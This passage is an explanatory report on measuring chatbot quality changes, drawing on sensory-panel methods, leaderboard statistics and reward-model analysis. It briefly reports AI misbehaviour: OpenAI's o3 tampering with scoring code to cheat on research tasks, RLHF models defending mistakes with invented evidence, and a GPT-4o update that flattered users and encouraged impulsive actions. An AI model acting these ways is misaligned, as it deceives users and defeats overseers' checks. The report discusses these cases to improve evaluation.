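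Daily tests can also find changes that users might miss. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked several chatbots the same questions twice a day, which let them see how much answers varied when the model was presumably the same. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5 said that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. These results show changes in behaviour but can't show whether capability changed, because opinions about presidents can't be marked right or wrong.

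### Complaints with a control group

A company can make complaints much more informative by introducing a change gradually. Suppose it gives a new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keeps the old one for another 900,000. In the next week, 60 people with the new version complain, and 270 with the old one do. At the old version's rate, the smaller group would have made only 30 complaints. The excess is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Both groups can read the same angry posts, so general suspicion should raise complaints in both. The company should not tell users which version they have, because the comparison would no longer be blind.

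Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence. Outsiders usually can't compare the old and new versions during a rollout because they don't know who has which. They can instead save their prompts and several answers to each, then send the same prompts again when they suspect a change. Someone who doesn't know which answers are newer can compare the two sets, and an answer key can show whether the new ones are correct less often.

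## What training and expertise add

Most people who vote on leaderboards or complain about a model have never practised judging answers. Food companies that need reliable judgments usually test and train people first. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Selection and training of sensory assessors* (2023) calls a sensory panel a "measuring instrument" whose results depend on its members. It distinguishes naive, screened, trained and expert assessors. Arena's voters are naive assessors, because anyone who visits the site can vote.

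### Building an olive-oil panel

Panels of trained tasters help grade virgin olive oil. The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024) recommends starting with two or three times as many candidates as the panel needs. The panel leader interviews them and rejects people who have little interest or time, or who can't express themselves clearly.

The candidates then smell pairs of samples and say whether the two are the same. In up to seven pairs, one glass holds a neutral oil and the other holds the same oil mixed with rancid oil, at a different concentration each time. In one more pair, both glasses hold the neutral oil. Candidates repeat the test if they report a difference between the neutral glasses, or if they notice a weak sample after missing a stronger one, because they may have been guessing. The group's threshold is the concentration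 at which 75% of its answers are correct, which is 0.39% rancid oil in the guide's example.

A harder test uses a row of 12 glasses arranged in order of strength. The candidate smells or tastes them, then leaves the room while the panel leader takes one out and closes the gap. The candidate then has to put it back in its place. Each candidate does this four times for each of four smells or tastes. Anyone who misses by more than three places on any try is rejected. The leader also squares each error, adds up the squares, and rejects anyone whose total is above 34. A candidate who is off by one place all 16 times scores 16 and passes, but one who is off by two places every time scores 64 and fails. The Council chose 34 so that a candidate who finds the right part of the row but guesses within it has less than a 5% chance of passing.

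The Council recommends about 40 hours of training. Tasters judge each oil alone, then discuss its qualities and how strong they are with the panel leader until they use the words and the scale in the same way. They also compare their scores for reference oils with the scores that established panels gave.

Other panels have trained for much less time or much more. *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements* describes one that met for an hour a week for four months. Its members first matched samples to words, then ranked four or five samples by strength, and finally gave scores, using reference samples for both ends of the scale. The six panelists in *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms* had completed 120 hours of training and more than 1,000 hours of testing.

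After training, the panel leader keeps checking the tasters against reference oils:

z = (taster's score − reference score) / standard deviation

With the Council's usual standard deviation of 0.7, a taster who gives 5.5 to an oil with a reference score of 4.0 has a z of 2.1, just past the warning limit of 2. During training, the leader averages each taster's z over all the reference oils in a session, and a taster whose average is above 3 or below −3 needs more training. This average can hide erratic scoring, since a taster who is far too high on one oil and far too low on the next may average zero. The leader therefore also serves the same oil twice and compares the two scores. Tasters who fail these checks leave the panel until they can pass them again.

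ISO uses "repeatability" for agreement when the same people judge the same products under the same conditions, and "reproducibility" for agreement across different conditions, assessors or panels. Neither guarantees that the judgments are right. Someone who always mistakes a winey smell for a rancid one makes repeatable judgments, so panels need reference samples as well as repeats.

### How much training helps

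According to *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat*, trained tasters are more sensitive because their judgments are less noisy. Halving the noise would double d-prime, and raising d-prime from 0.5 to 1.0 would cut the number of triangle tests needed from 3,811 to 276.

ASTM lists comparing consumers with trained panels among the uses of d-prime. One of the larger comparisons used an F statistic instead, which can be roughly converted to d-prime. In Olive's *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), 12 trained listeners and 256 untrained ones rated four loudspeakers. A listener's F is high when their ratings differ a lot between loudspeakers and little between repeats of the same one. Even professional audio reviewers scored only about a fifth as high as the trained listeners, according to Olive (2008). F compares variances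 while d-prime is measured in standard deviations, so a fivefold gap in F corresponds to a gap of at least √5 (about 2.2) times in d-prime.

Practice alone can raise d-prime, depending on the test. *Investigation of test performance over repeated sessions* compared 2-AFC with the A-Not A test, in which a judge receives one sample at a time and says whether it is the familiar product. Performance in 2-AFC levelled off after two sessions, but in A-Not A it was still improving after six. A chatbot user who wonders whether they are talking to the usual model is in effect taking an A-Not A test, so regular users may keep improving for a long time.

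Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, cite several studies in which training improved people's ability to tell samples apart and several in which it had no effect. They conclude that trained assessors do better mainly because they know the procedure and can describe what they perceive. Short familiarisation helps ordinary consumers too, and in descriptive work the first few sessions bring the largest gains.

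Training may also fail to carry over to new products. *Do trained assessors generalize their knowledge to new stimuli?* (Abdi, Valentin and Chollet, 2005) compared novices with people who had trained on beer for two years. The trained group was better at telling apart the beers it had studied, but not new ones. In a matching task, it was better with both. If the same holds for text, raters who have learned to spot one model's typical mistakes may have no advantage when its successor makes different ones.

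### Why trained panels don't usually judge liking

Sensory scientists normally ask trained panels to describe a product and ask consumers whether they like it. Ares and Varela give two reasons for not asking trained panels what they like. Assessors learn to set their own preferences aside and apply fixed criteria, so their preferences are no longer typical. A panel of about ten people is also far too small to represent a market.

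Training also changes how people perceive a product. *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels’ Vocabulary Generation, Attribute Identification* compared a panel of craft-beer drinkers with a panel of non-drinkers. Before training, the two panels differed in which beers they perceived as similar, but this difference disappeared after a few sessions. Such training is useful for describing beer, but a company can't use a trained panel to find out how untrained non-drinkers would react.

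Loudspeakers are an exception. Olive found that trained and untrained listeners had similar preferences, although the trained ones gave lower ratings, and concluded that trained listeners' preferences could safely stand in for consumers'. This substitution works if most people want the same thing from a loudspeaker. Arena's users are divided over tables and emoji, so a small panel could easily have a mix of tastes unlike theirs.

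If a trained panel with a proven ability to notice differences finds none in a large enough test, ordinary users are unlikely to notice any either. If the panel does find a difference, the developer still has to ask users whether they notice it and whether it bothers them.

### Training people to compare models

Each step in building an olive-oil panel has a counterpart for raters who compare models.

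| Olive-oil panel | Raters comparing models |
|---|---|
| Pairs with and without rancid oil | Pairs of answers in which one contains a planted error |
| Two neutral glasses | Two correct answers |
| Reference oils with known scores | Answers that specialists have already checked |
| Discussion of words and scores | A calibration round on what counts as an error |
| The same oil served twice | The same pair shown again later, with left and right swapped |

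An experimenter can plant an error by copying a correct answer and changing one fact, such as a filing deadline, while keeping the length and tone the same. The share of pairs in which a rater chooses the correct version is a direct estimate of *a*, the probability of choosing the right answer when only one is right.

The qualification test has to be long enough to distinguish good raters from guessers. With 20 such pairs and a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses every time has a 2% chance of passing, but a good rater with an *a* of 0.8 has a 20% chance of failing. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 27, both risks are about 2%. The International Olive Council describes the same trade-off among the cost of testing, the risk of rejecting good candidates by bad luck and the risk of accepting poor ones.

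Raters who get feedback during calibration should also see the answers again. In *Replicated Triangle Tests*, tasters who learned only whether each of their choices was right improved slightly if they were already good at the task and got worse if they were not. Tasters who could also taste the two products again, knowing which was which, improved more. The equivalent for text is to show the rater both answers again with the error marked.

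Repeated pairs reveal raters who choose at random, but not those who are consistently wrong. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times. Only the planted errors can expose that habit, and some of them must be in the longer answer.

An experimenter can use all these results to estimate each rater's ability separately. In *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, Linander (2018) develops models that estimate differences between raters on the d-prime scale and warns that analysts who ignore these differences can draw the wrong conclusions about products.

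Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. A changed date contradicts nothing else in the answer, but nothing there supports it either. The RLHF-trained models in Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, defended their mistakes with invented evidence. Some test pairs should therefore contain real mistakes that specialists have found in models' answers.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants took a screening test that included ranking answers, and OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its researchers. It then trained the contractors on the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

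That procedure covers screening, calibration and reproducibility. But it tests whether applicants agree with researchers, not whether they match known answers, so an applicant who notices an error the researchers missed loses marks. Rosset and colleagues came closer to a sensory panel by having annotators practise on ten agent tasks with known outcomes before judging new ones.

Practice can usefully reduce the number of votes an experimenter needs. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy. If they judged true and false sentences equally well, their d-prime rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. For two models that differ by 10 points in capability, the same improvement in *a* would cut the votes needed from about 4,200 to 2,500.

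### Recognising machine-written text

Studies of whether people can recognise machine-written text have produced very different results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Untrained readers did no better than chance. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training: detailed instructions, examples with explanations, and human and machine texts shown side by side. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and the improvement was not significant across all three kinds of text. Assuming readers were equally accurate with both sources, 55% corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.25.

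Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, had people read 300 non-fiction articles, judge whether a human or a model wrote each one, and explain why. The majority verdict of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. These readers had no special training or feedback, and the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised some of the machine-written articles. The readers looked for words that models overuse, but also noticed how formal, original and clear the writing was.

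Months of regular use may teach people more than a few minutes of instruction, which would fit the slow learning in the A-Not A test. But the two studies used different models and kinds of text, and Russell and colleagues relied on a handful of readers, so experience may not explain the whole gap. Both studies tested older models, and readers who knew the words GPT-4o often used may be less successful with a model released in 2026.

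Neither study shows that people can tell a better model from a worse one. A reader may recognize that a machine wrote two legal answers without knowing which one gives the right deadline. Recognition can even undermine a blind comparison, because frequent users who know a model's style may work out which answer it wrote and vote according to its reputation.

### Who counts as an expert?

Self-described experts may be no better than anyone else. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether the word "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Each person read a short explanation, saw ten examples and classified 48 comments.

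| Annotators | Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who reported expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Online workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The recruitment site's category was "English language", so the people who ticked it may not have had linguistics in mind. The students' lead looks large but could be due to chance, since there were only seven of them (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped. The result is a good reason to test raters' expertise instead of asking them about it, but it is weak evidence that local students are better.

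Some of the annotators' errors were reasonable. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators treated them as referring to an unspecified person, and Hartmann decided to revise the categories. Raters who disagree with the answer key may have found a fault in it, so a calibration round should let them explain their choices before anyone marks them down.

Real experts also disagree when a question has no single answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine specialists in language technology and IT had given to business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. It tested how often a small Llama model, given no examples, chose exactly the same score as each expert. The model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. These figures measure the model's agreement with each expert,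 so they are only indirect evidence of how much the experts differed from each other.

The researchers also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adjusting the model with both an expert's background and criteria made it match seven of the nine experts less often than adjusting it with the background alone. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or the model may have applied their criteria badly. The experts also answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have made their reasoning sound tidier than it was. Whatever the reason, a shared rubric may not be enough to make experts judge alike. Lin and colleagues found that the model matched experts more easily on qualities grounded in the proposal itself than on those that depended on values or outside knowledge.

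Expertise doesn't remove the influence of style. The practising lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study mostly stopped choosing the excellent legal documents when the weaker ones were longer.

### Rankings by experts

In model rankings, "expert" can describe either the prompts or the voters. In 2025, Arena introduced an Expert ranking that selects votes by how much expertise the prompt seems to require, without checking the voter's qualifications. SciArena, a site for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, collects its votes from researchers.

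If a ranking like these differs from a general one, the cause could be the prompts as well as the voters. Different prompts could also help explain why OpenAI's outside experts and SEAL Showdown's voters disagreed about GPT-5's longer reasoning. To find out what expertise adds, researchers would need to show experts and general voters the same pairs of answers and independently check which answers were correct. If the experts chose correct answers more often, their ranking would be better evidence of capability. If they were no more accurate, a different ranking might only reflect different tastes.

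### When better raters aren't enough

Training can reduce careless or inconsistent choices and teach people where to look for errors, but some tasks are too hard for the people judging them. In Hartmann's study, the majority verdict of the students and self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time, while the best AI model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5%. Hartmann could measure this only because the comments already had reliable labels, which a second linguist had checked. If the majority verdict had been the answer key, a perfect model would have scored 86.2%, and a model that made the same mistakes as the annotators would have scored 100%.

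Choosing better annotators would have helped only somewhat. One student was right 95.7% of the time, but the 20 best performers among the students and self-described experts averaged 78.5%. That average is probably too high, because Hartmann selected these 20 partly by their accuracy on the same comments. When no available rater can do a task reliably, the experimenter needs some other check, such as running a program against a thorough set of tests.

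Raters also can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the answers they read. A sample of 100 answers would probably contain none of the rare serious mistakes described earlier, so even a panel that catches every error wouldn't see them. The experimenter has to collect many more answers or choose prompts that are likely to provoke these mistakes.

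## Consequences for leaderboards and for training on human feedback

Arena's text ranking of November 22, 2026 draws on 9.2 million votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives the margin of error and number of votes for each of the top ten models. The last column below converts each model's rating gap from the leader into the share of people who should prefer the leader, using the Elo formula.

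| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Share preferring Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
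| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Out of 100 people comparing the first model with the tenth, about 54 should prefer the first.

If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for the gap between the scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Carbon and Argon, that is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, which is more than the 7-point gap between them. None of the ten models is clearly ahead of the one directly below it. Carbon is clearly ahead of every model from third place down, and Argon is clearly ahead of every model from fifth place down, but the votes don't show a clear difference between any two of the six models from fifth to tenth.

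Settling a 7-point gap by direct comparison would take about 26,000 decisive votes between the two models, and a 1-point gap would take about 1.3 million. Carbon has 4,255 votes against all its opponents combined. Yet a single point can change a model's rank. In the previous week's ranking, which IT之家 also reported, Fable 5.2 was seventh and Opus 4.6 eighth, both with a score of 1503. Fable 5.2 then lost a point, and the two swapped places.

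Probabilities would be more informative than ranks. Assuming normally distributed errors and no other information, there is about an 89% chance that voters really prefer Carbon to Argon, and about a 59% chance that they prefer Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2.

### The same models on a capability index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, puts some of these models much further apart than Arena does.

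| Model | Arena score | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 156 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 156 |

Arena's voters barely distinguish the four Claude models, which score within 2 points of each other, but the models' ECI scores range from 156 to 174. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 amounts to more than a year of progress.

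The ECI scores come from different dates, and the two models sometimes ran at different reasoning settings on the two scales. Neither could plausibly explain an 18-point gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a change of method in November moved scores by only about one point on average, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 before the change had an upper end of 163.

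OpenAI's models also do worse on Arena than on ECI. GPT-6 Astra held the ECI record until Fable 5.2 passed it, but no OpenAI model is among the top 15 in Arena's text ranking. The two kinds of ranking sometimes agree. Gemini 4 Carbon, the voters' favourite, was also first on a capability index in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the prompts. Arena presents the text ranking as a guide to the best model for "everyday chat", and on everyday questions one strong model will rarely be right where another is wrong. This makes g close to zero in the earlier formula for the preference margin, so style decides most votes.

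Arena's rankings for harder work fit this explanation. When people vote on web pages the models built, Fable 5.2 ranks first with a score of 1822. It leads Carbon by 53 points, which corresponds to winning 58% of votes between the two. Fable 5.2 also leads Arena's agent ranking by a wide margin, but on text it trails Carbon by 25 points. People can see whether a web page works, so both g and a (the chance that a rater picks the correct answer when only one is right) are probably higher for web pages than for text. But different people may vote in each ranking, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole reversal.

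A capability index isn't a perfect standard either, because models have different strengths. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

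### Private testing of many variants

A developer can improve its position on a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere and colleagues, reported that Arena had let a few developers do this privately. Meta had tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

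Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. If all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 10 points, like Carbon's, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models, chance alone put their scores 17 points apart.

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so that nobody can simply report the best score from private tests. It also said that any developer may submit variants, that the paper's simulations were flawed and that many of its figures were wrong.

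If the published rating relies on new votes, Arena's policy can remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not the advantage of choosing a variant that voters actually prefer. If the 27 variants differ in popularity with a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner will be about 28 points more popular than the average variant, and that lead will persist in new votes. This is a fair result for a popularity ranking, but if the variants differ only in tone and layout, the developer has gained those points without making the model more capable.

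Llama 4 shows how much such tuning can matter. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly released version first appeared in 32nd place. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. Arena also changed its rules.

Singh and colleagues also argued that developers with more models on Arena learn more about what its users ask and like. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, they trained one model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The first won 23.5% of its comparisons on a benchmark called Arena-Hard, and the second won 49.9%. An AI judge decides those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would favor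 the second model as strongly.

### Random errors and shared bias

Errors in people's choices matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because the model learns from them. Random errors do much less harm than errors that many raters share.

Suppose attentive raters choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 90% of the time. A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula will learn a reward gap between the two answers equal to the log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose raters get tired and a share e of their choices flips at random. The correct answer then wins 0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e of the votes.

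| Choices that flip (e) | Votes for the correct answer | Learned reward gap | Votes needed to detect the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | about 16 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | about 46 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | about 410 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The gap shrinks but stays positive as long as fewer than half the choices flip. Collecting more votes therefore solves the problem, but may be expensive.

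More votes don't correct a bias that raters share. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a plain correct one. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A million more votes would only make that estimate more precise.

Training can then amplify the bias. Developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution to that problem is:

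new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives the flattering answer half the time and the reward gap is 0.41, full optimisation raises that share to 60% when β is 1, 79% when β is 0.3 and 98% when β is 0.1. The model can therefore end up giving the flattering answer almost every time even if only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

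Random errors have no such effect. With 40% of choices flipped, the correct answer still has an advantage of 0.32, and with a β of 0.1 the model answers correctly 96% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution and reward models make mistakes, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for a particular model.

### When raters can't see which answer is correct

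For pairs in which exactly one answer is right, the reward gap for correctness is ln(a/(1 − a)). If a is 0.75, as it was for individual fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, the gap is 1.10. If a is 0.5, the gap is zero, and the votes contain no information about correctness. The votes still reflect any preference for confidence, length or flattery, so the model learns that instead.

Training can also weaken the signal it depends on. In Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers, *a* fell from about 0.59 before training to 0.52 afterwards in one setting, which would shrink the gap from 0.36 to 0.08. If wrong answers became persuasive enough to push *a* below one half, further training on the votes would favour wrong answers.

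A reward model may be able to apply what it learned from easy questions to hard ones. If raters reliably reward correct arithmetic in short problems, a reward model that can solve longer problems may reward correctness there too. But the raters' votes on the longer problems couldn't confirm that it was doing so.

Reward models face a different problem when both answers are correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. The researchers had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, then removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, were factually inconsistent or ignored the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a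 pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

On creative texts, standard reward models, which score a text with a single number, chose the annotators' favourite only 52.7% of the time on average. The researchers contrast this with 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. They conclude that training on preferences mainly teaches reward models to spot objective errors. General-purpose AI judges did little better on the creative texts, at 53.9%.

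Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, but by less than the paper's abstract suggests. The 81.8% in the abstract is the best model's score in English. The three models average about 65% across both languages.

Some other results also need careful interpretation. One standard reward model reached 62.6% in English, far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Two others have almost identical English results in every genre, possibly because of a copying error, but leaving one out barely changes the average. The paper also stresses that one reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. These percentages match 2 and 9 correct out of 11, so the contrast may be based on very few poems.

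The benchmark shows that a reward model can be good at detecting errors but poor at predicting taste. Neither ability helps with errors that the original raters couldn't see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025, and withdrew it within a week because the model's responses had become sycophantic. OpenAI described the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2.

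OpenAI had wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

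For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1.0 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.8 points higher on users' ratings. If the two rewards count equally, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points, but if the developer increases the weight on users' ratings by half, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how randomly assigned groups respond to two versions. The evaluation results looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it.

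Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

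Afterwards, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even if A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy to the evaluations it uses in release decisions
- give more weight to testers who talk to the model and report concerns
- let some users try versions early and comment on them
- announce small updates as well as large ones.

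In sensory science, the A/B test would be classed as an affective test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The expert testers had noticed a difference they couldn't name, like judges who find the odd sample in a triangle test. OpenAI should then have run a directed test of possible explanations.

Such a test could have been small. OpenAI could have written prompts in which the user confidently says something false, then counted how often each version's answers agreed with the false claim. If the rate had been 10% for the old version and 20% for the new one, about 220 prompts for each version would have given a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

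These accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, which didn't publish the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how strong the users' preference was. But they are unusually direct evidence that a worse model can do well in user tests, because OpenAI had good reason to prefer a different conclusion.

### A protocol for comparing two versions

A developer can avoid relying on any one kind of judgment by running five tests on the same two versions of a model. The prompts should come from the work the model will do, and each human test should use different people, so that answering one question doesn't influence people's answers to the next.

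1. **Objective task scores.** Both versions attempt the same 950 tasks, which have an answer key. If about 10% of results change between versions, this gives a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point fall.
2. **Same-model control pairs.** Three hundred people vote on two independent answers from one version. Their votes show how often people call a tie when the model hasn't changed, and whether they favour the left-hand answer.
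3. **A discrimination test.** Each of 276 judges receives three folders of four answers, two folders from one version and one from the other, and picks the odd folder. At least 106 must be right for significance at the 5% level.
4. **A directed question about correctness.** Raters see pairs in which only one answer is right and choose the one with fewer errors. Their success rate is an estimate of a.
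5. **A preference vote.** People choose the answer they like better until there are 731 decisive votes, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 56% preference.

The number of preference votes to collect should depend on the smallest margin that would matter to the developer. Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and using the result to calculate how many are needed. A pilot that small can be badly misleading. In Lee's example, 50 votes split 56% to 44%, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true preference could be much stronger, absent or reversed. Lee is right that a comparison with too few votes should be reported as underpowered.

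Suppose the five tests give these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Task scores | 62 tasks go from right to wrong, and 33 from wrong to right |
| Control pairs | 90 ties, 108 votes for the left-hand answer and 102 for the right-hand one |
| Discrimination | 130 of 276 judges are right |
| Directed question | Two raters judge each of the 95 tasks whose result changed, and choose the correct answer 110 times out of 190 |
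| Preference | 409 of 731 decisive votes are for the new version |

The control pairs show no bias toward either side. People can tell the two versions apart (d-prime of about 1.3), and 56% of voters prefer the new one. But the new version's accuracy on the tasks is 3 percentage points lower, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The new version could lose accuracy and still win the vote because raters choose the correct answer only 58% of the time. At that rate, a 3-point loss of accuracy should lower its share of the vote by only about 0.2 points (0.03 × (0.58 − 0.50)). It won 56% of the vote, so people must have liked something else about it. The developer should find out what that was and try to keep it while restoring the accuracy.

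Other combinations call for different conclusions:

| Can people tell them apart? | Preference vote | Task scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Even | Equivalent | The versions are interchangeable for these prompts, if the tests were large enough |
| No | Even | New version worse | People are missing a loss of capability |
| Yes | Even | Equivalent | Tastes are divided, or people don't mind the change |
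| Yes | New version preferred | Equivalent | The style has improved for these raters |
| Yes | New version preferred | New version better | A real improvement, though style may explain the votes |
| Yes | Old version preferred | New version better | People dislike the new style, or the tasks omit something they value |
| No | New version preferred | Any | The discrimination test was probably too small, since a real preference requires some perceived difference |

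Before trusting the human tests, the developer should also run a sham test to check that the presentation doesn't reveal which version is which.

### Which parts can people leave to machines?

Automatic checks can replace human raters when a task has a definite answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and for programs that pass tests. One version improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a set of competition problems without learning from any human preferences. Such training doesn't depend on raters' ability to see errors.

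However, a model can exploit a weak check just as it can exploit a rater's bias. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. The protocol should therefore score tasks with checks that the model can't change, and somebody should read a sample of the attempts that pass.

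Rubrics can help when an answer has no single correct form but experts can list what it should contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the answer tells someone with dangerous symptoms to seek emergency care. An AI model then checks each answer against the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used checklists like these to train models, which scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than models trained on an AI judge's overall rating. Part of that gain may come from training and testing with the same kind of measure, since HealthBench uses rubrics. Scoring with a rubric also misses errors that its writers didn't anticipate.

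AI assistance is most useful when raters are asked specifically about correctness. Raters in Jain and colleagues' study often followed an AI's verdict when it was wrong, so a developer should show raters the sources the AI found but not its verdict.

A program can also test more cheaply than a panel whether two versions' outputs differ statistically, but only a human panel can show whether people notice the difference. The preference vote is the hardest to replace. AI judges scored 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench, which is close to guessing, and even the best reward model disagreed with the annotators on almost a fifth of the English pairs. DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences when it trained R1 to be helpful in general conversation, where it had no answer key.
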